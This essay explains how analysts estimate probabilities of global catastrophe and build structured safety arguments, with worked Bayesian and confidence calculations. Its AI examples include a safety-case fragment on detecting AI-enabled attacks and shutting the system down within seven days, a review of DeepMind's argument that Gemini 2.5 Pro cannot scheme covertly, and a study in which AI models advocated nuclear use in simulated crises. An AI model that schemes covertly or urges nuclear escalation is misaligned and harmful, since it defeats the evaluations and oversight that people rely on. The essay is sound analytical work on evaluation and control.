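# Judging the probability of catastrophe by structured argument

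## What does it mean to give a probability to a catastrophe that has never happened?

Catastrophic risk assessment is the attempt to judge how likely very large harms are and how bad they would be. Insurers and engineers can start from a record of past cases when they assess floods, aircraft crashes and factory fires. Nobody has such a record for a nuclear war that ends civilisation, an engineered pandemic that kills most people alive, a physics experiment that destroys the planet, or an artificial intelligence that drives humanity extinct. The chance of such an improbable but very harmful outcome is called a tail risk, after the thin ends of the curve that shows how probable each outcome is.

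The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of choice. *Extinction of the human species* gives two definitions in current use. One requires 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. A probability of "global catastrophe" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies the threshold. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) points out in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that an analyst needs both the chance of the event and the chance that its harm passes the threshold. With invented figures, if the chance of nuclear war in a century were 10% and the chance that such a war would end civilisation were 5%, the chance of civilisation ending that way would be 0.5%.

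### Frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" has two readings, which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, set side by side. For a frequentist, a probability is a fact about how often something happens when the same conditions recur. If a volcano has erupted about once every 200 years, its annual probability is about 1 in 200, and the way to improve the figure is to count more eruptions. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief. The assessor starts from a prior, which is her belief before she looks at the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

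odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Someone who gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should raise that probability to about 1 in 100.

Human extinction has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated from how often it occurs. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, add that even how extinction relates to events that do have a frequency, such as supervolcanic eruptions or nuclear near misses, is partly a matter of judgement. So "the chance of extinction this century is one in a thousand" can only express how strongly someone believes it will happen. That doesn't make the number arbitrary, because a Bayesian should give reasons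 for it, and others can challenge those reasons or update the number themselves.

### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts also distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) A player has seen only three of the die's faces, one with a star and two blank, and has to judge how likely she is to roll a star.

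Her answer depends on the question. She has seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. If asked how confident the evidence allows her to be that a star will come up, she answers 1/6, because she knows of only one star among the six faces. If asked how likely a star is, she may answer 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star. If asked how plausible a star is, she answers 4/6, because she can rule out only the two blanks. Lohn builds formal measures, called Belief and Plausibility, on the lowest and highest of these answers.

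The answers differ because they assume different values of q, the chance that an unseen face carries a star. The chance of rolling a star is (1 + 3q)/6, which is 1/6 if q is 0, 1/3 if q is 1/3, and 4/6 if q is 1. A player who thinks each unseen face is as likely to be starred as blank gets 5/12, about 42%. The evidence does not determine q. A committed Bayesian will correctly reply that anyone who has to bet must settle on some q, and hence on one number, but that number does not show how much of it came from the faces seen and how much from the guess about q.

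Turning over a fourth face narrows the gap between the lowest and highest possible answers from 3/6 to 2/6, whatever the face shows. Turning over all six eliminates the gap, but the roll is still random. Kutej and Rass (2026) make the same distinction in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*: research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. They treat ignorance of the possible outcomes as a separate condition, in which the analyst is like a player who doesn't know how many faces the die has.

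Lohn thinks our uncertainty about existential risks from AI comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. One of his examples is a study in which AI models advocated the tactical use of nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Researchers can estimate that frequency more precisely by rerunning the simulation. But the study modelled a world of two rival powers, as around 1960, and we don't know how a crisis would unfold among today's several powers or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice.

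### Where observation runs out

Could patience replace judgement? Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials, and it never happens. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the record leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety researchers use it. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the strongest claim the trial supports is that fewer than 1 in 500 will.

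Supporting a claim that an event has a probability of less than one in a million per trial takes about three million trials without the event. At one trial a day, that is more than 8,000 years.

Now let each trial be a year of history. Ten thousand years without some catastrophe give an upper bound on its probability of 0.03% a year, or about 3% a century. Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers give a bound of 3.75% a year, which compounds to about 98% over a century. The 98% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and it shows that the peaceful record alone is consistent with almost any probability of such a war in the next hundred years.

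When the record is short, a Bayesian estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose one assessor starts with a vague prior that averages 1 in 2 a year, and another with a firmer prior that averages 1 in 1,000. A standard updating rule adds each year without a catastrophe to the weight of the prior. After a hundred such years, their estimates are 1 in 102 and 1 in 1,100, still about a factor of ten apart. After a million, they would agree almost exactly.

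The arithmetic also overstates what the record shows, because it assumes that somebody would have noticed the event and that the odds have stayed the same. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Beard and colleagues note that air travel, megacities and factory farming have probably changed the odds of a pandemic. They also describe the "anthropic shadow": extinction leaves no one to record it, so every living observer looks back on a history without one, however high the risk was. In *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, Baum (2022) finds flaws in the popular argument that natural hazards are negligible because humanity has survived so far, and concludes that the natural risk may be significantly larger than earlier analyses had found.

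Near misses add some evidence when few catastrophes have been recorded. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century has about a two-in-three chance of passing without a strike, and an estimate based only on that century's strikes would then be zero. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would correct that estimate.

### Probability, confidence and weight of evidence

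Rowe and Beard cite an analysis that estimated, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001% and 7%. The probability is how likely the war is in a given year, and the top of its estimated range is 7,000 times the bottom. The 90% confidence is the degree of belief that the probability falls within that range. The weight of the evidence is the amount of relevant and reliable information behind the range and the confidence level, and it can increase without changing either.

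Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers may take a wide range of estimates as a sign that nobody knows anything and set the risk aside, even though an upper end of 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention.

### How researchers have produced the numbers

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, which they define broadly to include human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes linked with either. They then assessed ten methods for quantifying such hazards, including two that nobody had yet used for this purpose.

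Some methods need almost no evidence about the hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which starts from the idea that people alive now are probably not among the very first humans. If at least 5% of all humans who will ever live have already lived, at most 19 times as many people will live in the future as have lived so far. Depending on the version and its assumptions, the estimated chance that humanity dies out ranges from below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years to 20% over the next century.

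Other methods build a model from observations. The simplest, called toy models, extend a historical pattern or multiply a few probabilities together. Fault trees and Bayesian networks map how failures in parts of a system combine, and a few groups have adapted large scientific models of climate or disease. Models don't guarantee agreement. Two analyses of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic used the same toy model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

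Estimates can also come from opinion. In the review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's judgement without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. The more disciplined methods of using opinion weight experts by their record, let people trade on their forecasts, or take a panel through several rounds of anonymous estimates and reasons, as the Delphi technique does.

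*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* rates each method on a four-point scale for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility to people who make or discuss policy. In the ratings below, an asterisk marks those that the reviewers were less sure of.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
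| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Existential risk overall |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* | None |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
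| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Existential risk overall, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Enhanced elicitation (Delphi and similar) | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
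| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | Existential risk overall |

No method is rated best overall. The ratings are the reviewers' own informal judgements, and almost have to be, because there are no extinctions to test the methods against.

The reviewers advise choosing a method based on the available resources and how the estimate will be used, rather than following whatever is customary for the hazard, as researchers have tended to do. They want much more structured elicitation, meaning planned procedures for getting probability judgements from experts, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm. They are most critical of researchers for often leaving out their reasoning and uncertainty, which would take little effort to include. They suspect researchers do this to protect their reputations, since admitting doubt makes an author look less credible. Poor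 estimates also keep circulating when better ones exist. As a good example, the reviewers point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely an outcome is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding.

Baum points out in his reply that the methods rated as producing good results are also hard to use. In the table, adapted large-scale models get the best marks for quality and the worst for accessibility, and the doomsday argument gets the reverse. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept the trade-off but answer that the field could easily do better on both counts. That seems right for the easiest improvements, such as writing down one's reasons, which takes no modelling skill.

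Baum also asks when anyone needs a probability. GCRI argues that an action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Rowe and Beard had similarly distinguished an insurer, who needs an accurate probability, from a government choosing between two hazards, which may only need to know which is more likely.

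When a probability is worth estimating, analysts gather the available evidence, such as near misses, test results, model runs and records of smaller disasters. They write an argument from that evidence to a claim about the catastrophe, laid out so that a critic can challenge any single step. Experts estimate probabilities for the steps that no data cover, and someone combines these into an overall judgement. The analysts then have to report the result without overstating its precision, and a regulator, company or minister has to make a decision based on it. The order of this work is loose. If an analyst combining the probabilities finds that one step accounts for most of the uncertainty, they will go back and look for better evidence on that step.

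## How does a structured argument connect evidence to a claim about catastrophe?

Engineers can be more confident that an airliner is safe than testing alone would justify. Regulations require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the whole working life of an aircraft type, or at most about one per billion flight hours. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or around 115,000 years. Regulators certify airliners after far less testing, and the safety record supports their decisions. Less testing is enough because they already have good reason to think that the design contains few or no critical faults.

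Those reasons form an argument about how the system works, what could go wrong and why the precautions are adequate. Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a safety case. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

### Toulmin's scheme

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The claim is the conclusion the arguer wants others to accept, and the data are the facts she offers for it. The warrant is the general rule that allows the step from the data to the claim, and the rebuttal is an exception to that rule. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (data), so he is presumably a British subject (claim), because people born in Bermuda generally are (warrant), unless both his parents were foreigners (rebuttal).

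A safety argument has the same parts. Suppose a company rehearses an emergency shutdown of its AI system, finishes within a day, and concludes that it would do the same in a real emergency. The warrant is that people behave in emergencies as they do in rehearsals. A possible rebuttal is that executives may refuse to switch off a profitable product. A critic can accept everything the company reports about the rehearsal and still reject the conclusion by disputing the warrant.

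### Two notations

Safety engineers draw structured arguments as trees, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claims are "goals", a "strategy" explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a "solution" refers to the data or results at the bottom. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. They also sketch a GSN safety case for AI. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its strategy is to address in turn each dangerous event the analysts have identified. For each event, further goals cover controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each of these goals has its own evidence.

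The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has claims in place of goals, arguments in place of strategies and evidence in place of solutions. Bloomfield and Rushby have built a stricter method on it, called Assurance 2.0, which allows only five kinds of step. Three of them do most of the work in the AI example below:

- Decomposition breaks a claim into sub-claims, such as one for each hazard or each component.
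- Substitution replaces a claim with a related one that is easier to assess.
- Evidence incorporation supports a claim at the bottom of the tree, a leaf claim, directly with evidence.

The remaining two are concretion, which makes a vague claim precise, and calculation, which derives one claim from others by computation.

A structured argument usually takes two steps to get from evidence to a useful claim. An evidence-incorporation step uses the evidence to support a claim about "something measured", for example that the engineers reviewed the requirements. A substitution step then leads from that claim to one about "something useful", for example that the requirements correctly describe what the system should do. The substitution needs its own justification, because the engineers may have reviewed the requirements as recorded and still missed an error.

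Bloomfield and Rushby want every step between claims to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims guarantee the claim they support. If they only suggest it, the step is fallacious or a sub-claim is missing. The missing sub-claim is often a side-claim, which states why the other sub-claims are enough. For example, an argument that goes through the hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete and that the analysts have also considered them in combination. Once the side-claim is written down, a reviewer can ask for evidence that it is true.

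### The seven-day shutdown

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It starts from a safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, in which the top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One branch covers conventional attacks, where the claim is that the system would give attackers no uplift, meaning no increase in their chance of causing harm. Another branch covers novel attacks. Developers can't test whether a system would help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so this branch relies on noticing such an attack quickly and switching the system off before the damage grows too large.

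Barrett and colleagues expand this branch with details they invented for illustration. One of its claims sets a time limit:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company needs at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline |
| Sub-claim on detection | Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day |
| Sub-claim on revision | The company updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack |
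| Sub-claim on shutdown | The company takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false |
| Side-claim | These activities follow one another without delay |

The periods of one day, five days and one day guarantee a shutdown within seven days only if the side-claim is true. Without it, the updated safety case could wait two days for a board meeting, and the shutdown could come on the ninth day even though all three sub-claims were true. With it, anyone who accepts the four lower statements cannot consistently deny the claim.

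The sub-claim on shutdown rests on a successful test of the emergency protocol. That step has a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater, or stated reason for doubt, to it: there is evidence that people do not follow the protocol when decision-makers are under pressure to keep the system online.

A seven-day limit helps only if an attack does tolerable damage in that time. Another part of the argument therefore starts from the historical claim that no novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. By substitution, it concludes that a novel attack made with AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The side-claim has to justify treating past attacks as a guide to attacks made with AI. Even if it can, the periods don't match, because the shutdown limit includes up to a day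 before anyone notices the attack, while the historical figure leaves out damage done before detection. This part of the argument also considers only financial harm, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Defeaters serve the same purpose as Toulmin's rebuttals, and Barrett and colleagues sort them by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, which counts against the sub-claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself. In the shutdown example, a critic might discover that the team under test had timed itself. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. The critic might accept that the test took less than a day but deny that it shows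 what executives would do with revenue at stake.

Authors use different labels. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use only two, and count insufficient evidence as a form of undercutting. One fact can also both rebut and undercut. For example, evidence that people ignore the protocol under pressure rebuts the side-claim that the test was representative, and so undercuts the inference from the test to the sub-claim about shutdown.

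In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The analysts then investigate the defeater, and if it is sound, they must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept what remains as a minor residual risk. For the shutdown protocol, Barrett and colleagues suggest having an independent authority oversee the decision to shut down.

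People who have built a system and want to release it are poorly suited to finding the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work as in a courtroom, with developers arguing as strongly as they can for safety and other people, some from outside the company, trying to break the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

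### Does removing a doubt raise confidence or restore it?

Some engineers build the whole case by eliminative argumentation. They list the reasons why the top-level claim could be false, called defeaters, and try to refute each one. Confidence in the claim is supposed to grow as they resolve more defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues proposed recording this confidence as a "Baconian probability", written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x the number resolved. A score of 3|4 means that the analysts have resolved three of four defeaters, not that the claim has a 75% probability of being true. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence.

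An analyst can also inflate a simple count of answered doubts by adding trivial ones. Adding and answering 16 trivial doubts turns 3|4 into 19|20, even though the one serious doubt remains unanswered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that analysts record how severe each doubt is and why they included or dismissed it.

Researchers disagree about whether refuting a doubt should leave the assessor more confident than she was at the start. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, write that refuting a defeater "leaves the original case unscathed", which suggests that confidence returns to its earlier level. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open, but in one illustration they assume that refuting the doubt about detection raises the probability of that sub-claim, given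 its evidence, from 0.6 to 0.85.

Bayesian arithmetic settles much of the dispute. Take the claim that the company will shut its system down within a day, and the doubt that executives would overrule the protocol. Suppose the doubt has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the claim has a 30% chance of being true, and if it isn't, a 95% chance. The overall probability of the claim is then

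0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82

If somebody then refutes the doubt about stubborn executives, the probability becomes 95%. An assessor who had allowed for this doubt from the beginning started at 82%, so her confidence should rise. An assessor who had never thought of it started at 95%, should have dropped to 82% when a critic raised it, and now returns to 95%. Refuting a doubt should therefore raise confidence above its starting point only if the starting figure allowed for that doubt.

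The results of the search can justify a further change. If competent critics look hard and find few doubts, that is some evidence that few remain undiscovered. If every meeting produces a new serious objection, the analysts should expect more, even if they have answered every objection so far.

### Weighing evidence

At the bottom of the tree, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to treat a leaf claim as true. Write P(C) for the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C|E) for its probability afterwards. A high P(C|E) may owe nothing to the evidence, because the claim may have looked almost certain already. Philosophers have therefore proposed measures of how much the evidence changed. Barrett and colleagues give two of them, named after John Maynard Keynes and Ellery Eells:

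Keynes = log(P(C|E) ÷ P(C))

Eells = P(C|E) − P(C)

Suppose two companies each claim that they can shut down their AI system within a day, and each passes the same drill. A company that has this ability passes the drill 90% of the time, and a company that lacks it passes 10% of the time. One company has a long record of fast shutdowns, so the prior probability of its claim is 0.90. The other has always been slow, and the prior for its claim is 0.01. Bayes' theorem and natural logarithms give these results:

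| | High prior | Low prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the drill | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the drill | 0.988 | 0.083 |
| Keynes measure | 0.093 | 2.12 |
| Eells measure | 0.088 | 0.073 |

By the Keynes measure, which depends on the proportional change in probability, the drill mattered more for the slow company, whose probability grew more than eightfold. It mattered slightly more for the fast company by the Eells measure, which depends on the change in percentage points. Neither measure shows whether a regulator should rely on the claim. The slow company has by far the higher Keynes score, but its claim still has about a 92% chance of being false.

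I. J. Good took the logarithm of a different ratio, the one that multiplies the odds in Bayes' theorem. In the example, that ratio is 90% ÷ 10%, or 9, for both companies, because the drill was equally informative about each. Good's measure is better for judging the strength of a piece of evidence separately from what people believed before they saw it.

If the evidence is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence has no weight. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that determines whether a system has passed its tests. Engineers had checked the tool thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old check provides no evidence that the tool works for the new ones.

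A second piece of evidence adds most when it is unlike the first. Barrett and colleagues give the formula

P(C|E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂|E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but not if the claim is also true. Suppose a company monitors security feeds shared between businesses, and its results make the claim of fast detection 80% likely. It then adds a feed that mostly repeats the same reports. Good results from that feed have a 96% chance if the claim is true and a 91% chance if it is false, so they raise the probability only to about 81%. Monitoring criminal chat groups instead might raise the probability much more. If good results there have an 85% chance when the claim is true and a 10% chance when it is false, they raise it from 80% to 97%.

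All these figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Experts have to supply the probabilities, and Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for how much weight is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby don't advocate using numbers in most cases. They think the benefit comes mainly from having to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and that "low", "medium" and "high" are often adequate answers.

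### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers tried this on a real AI safety case and also gave their result in words. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed how strongly the model's test results support the claims about what it cannot do. They asked whether the tests were a reasonable stand-in for the ability in question, whether the model robustly did badly on them, and how far that result applies to real use.

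The reviewers graded the evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation for narrow claims about how the model performs on the tests DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation for the claims that matter in deployment, which are that the model lacks the abilities in real use.

The grade drops at the step from what the tests measured to a more useful claim, and Good's ratio shows why. Suppose a model that lacks an ability has a 90% chance of poor test results, while a model that can reliably do the tested tasks has a 20% chance. The ratio for the narrow claim, that the model can't reliably do those tasks, is then 4.5. But a model might have the ability in real use and still do badly because the tests set the wrong tasks or gave it the wrong tools. If a model with the ability in real use has a 60% chance of poor results, the ratio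 for the broader claim, that the model lacks the ability, is only 1.5. The reviewers published no such numbers in their main text. They considered the required probabilities highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreement was about whether the tests measure the right thing.

The two team members who did the weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". This verdict is somewhat more credible because Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, helped devise Assurance 2.0.

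### Do AI safety cases follow established practice?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, leave out too much of the engineering practice they are named after. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until they decommission the system. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model can be released because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds at it is one check among many. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because they have worked in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues say that this reasoning fails if the AI versions omit the techniques that made them work.

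They also criticize the template behind the seven-day fragment because it supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence and leaves out the argument. The expanded version by Barrett and colleagues largely fixes this by putting sub-claims and side-claims between the evidence and the claim.

The complaint about timing is harder to answer. Much of the later work builds on the framework by Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately limited it to deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues respond that this separates stages that affect one another, because the choice of training data, for example, can determine which dangerous abilities a model has to begin with.

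Established practice can't simply be copied, though. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 partly because of the challenge of systems that rely on machine learning. But their paper on assessing confidence, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, deals mainly with conventional systems such as flight controls, and it requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works for confidence to be justified. No developer understands a large neural network that well. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. They are still right to demand evidence from a model's whole life, because records of how developers chose the training data and responded to early warning signs differ in kind from test results and so may add more to a case than another test of the finished model.

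## How are doubts about the steps of an argument added up?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case graded evidence in words, but an assessor also needs a rule for combining confidence in the leaf claims into confidence in the top-level claim. An argument can have twenty steps that each look solid and still reach a doubtful conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that 15 to 25 claims held with "high" confidence might together justify only "medium" confidence. If "high" means 97% and the claims are independent, the chance that twenty claims are all true is 54%.

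### Multiplying confidences or adding doubts

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules. Both start from a deductive step, in which the sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and the side-claim W together guarantee the parent claim C. C is therefore at least as probable as the combination of everything beneath it:

P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ)

Suppose the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the others. The right-hand side is then a simple product, which gives the product rule:

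confidence in C = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The sum-of-doubts rule works from the chance of failure. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The step can fail only if at least one of the claims beneath C is false, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. So

confidence in C ≥ 1 − (doubt about W + doubt about S₁ + … + doubt about Sₙ)

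This lower bound needs no assumption about how the claims depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it assumes independence, reasoning that doubts about independent claims add up. The chance that at least one claim is false equals the sum of the doubts only when no two of the claims can be false together. If two independent claims each carry a doubt of 10%, that chance is 19%, and whatever the dependence between them, it is never more than 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, identify the rule as a standard result, the Fréchet lower bound.

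For the seven-day shutdown, Barrett and colleagues give the sub-claims on detection, revision and shutdown illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. With no doubt about the side-claims, the two rules give:

Product: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432

Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3

The chance that all three sub-claims are true could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. It is 0.3 if no two of them fail together, and 0.6 if revision and shutdown fail only when detection fails too. If one overstretched team handles all three tasks, its failures will tend to coincide, and the chance will be above 0.432, which is its value if the failures are independent.

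Barrett and colleagues also allow for doubts about the side-claims beneath the three sub-claims, such as whether the shutdown drill was representative. This lowers the confidences in the sub-claims to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. The doubts now add up to 0.52 + 0.19 + 0.44 = 1.15, so the lower bound is negative and counts as zero. The product of the confidences is still about 0.2. A lower bound of zero is consistent with every probability, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives the assessor no information here.

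### What 95% confidence requires

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day limit, calculating the confidence p that each component of their fragment would need if all had the same p. The fragment has seven components: the three sub-claims, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that rules out delays between the activities.

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

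Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

The two rules give nearly the same answer, about 99.3%, because small independent doubts hardly overlap. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach for claims about AI systems and the people who run them. The fragment is also only a small part of a safety case. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

For a claim about catastrophe, even 95% confidence is a low target. Suppose the top-level claim is that a deployment will not cause mass deaths, and a regulator will tolerate a doubt of 1 in 10,000. If the argument has seven components, the doubt about each can average only about 1 in 70,000, and nobody can justify that figure for a claim about how executives will behave under pressure.

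Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that anyone who needs a probability for the system should make it part of the claim being argued for. The claim might be that the annual chance of a stated level of harm is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor's confidence in that claim, say 90%, is separate from the chance of harm.

### Why low confidence is not high risk

A confidence of 0.432 in the seven-day limit does not mean that the company has a 56.8% chance of missing it. The three sub-claims are enough for the limit to hold, but it can also hold without them. Detection could take two days and revision only three, and the system would still be offline within a week. If the company would meet the limit in half of the cases where some sub-claim fails, the probability that it meets the limit is

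0.432 + 0.5 × 0.568 = 0.716

A late shutdown leads to catastrophe only if somebody uses the system for a novel attack and the attack does enormous damage before the system goes offline. If the chance of that, given a late shutdown, is 1 in 1,000, the 28.4% chance of a late shutdown contributes a risk of about 1 in 3,500.

This isn't reassuring in itself, because the safety case provides neither the "half" nor the "1 in 1,000". A regulator who finds the argument weak has lost a reason to believe that the risk is low and has to estimate it some other way.

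Both rules also penalise thoroughness, because any extra claim that carries some doubt lowers the result, even if it only states an assumption the argument already needed. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this with an adjustment factor, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Independent lines of support

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Their complaint is that the results are always very low and hardly depend on the shape of the argument. The logical check requires every sub-claim to be true, but sub-claims can support a parent claim in quite different ways, and the calculation should reflect that. Their example has three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

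| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all needed (product) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the hazards | average of the three | 0.85 |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | largest of the three | 0.9 |
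| Independent lines of support for the same claim | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the second and third sub-claims, assuming the earlier ones are true. Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day shutdown in this group because revision starts from a detected attack, and shutdown starts from a revised safety case. If the experts' estimates already account for this dependence, the product rule gives the exact chance that all three sub-claims hold.

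The last row changes the arithmetic most, because doubts multiply when separate lines of evidence support one claim. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

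That result depends on what the 90% means. If static analysis would rule out 90% of the possible faults, independently of testing, the calculation is correct. But if the engineers were already 90% confident before doing either, static analysis added nothing, and the combined confidence stays at 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in a side-claim that the two lines of evidence are independent and different enough. With 90% confidence in that side-claim, 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. This reduction is too large, because the engineers would still have that 95% even if the lines overlapped completely. The figure should be about 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99%.

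For very small probabilities, the independence of the lines of argument matters far more than the strength of any one of them. Three independent lines that each leave a 1% doubt together leave a doubt of 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same mistaken assumption ruins all three, the total doubt is about 1 in 1,000.

### Graded argumentation

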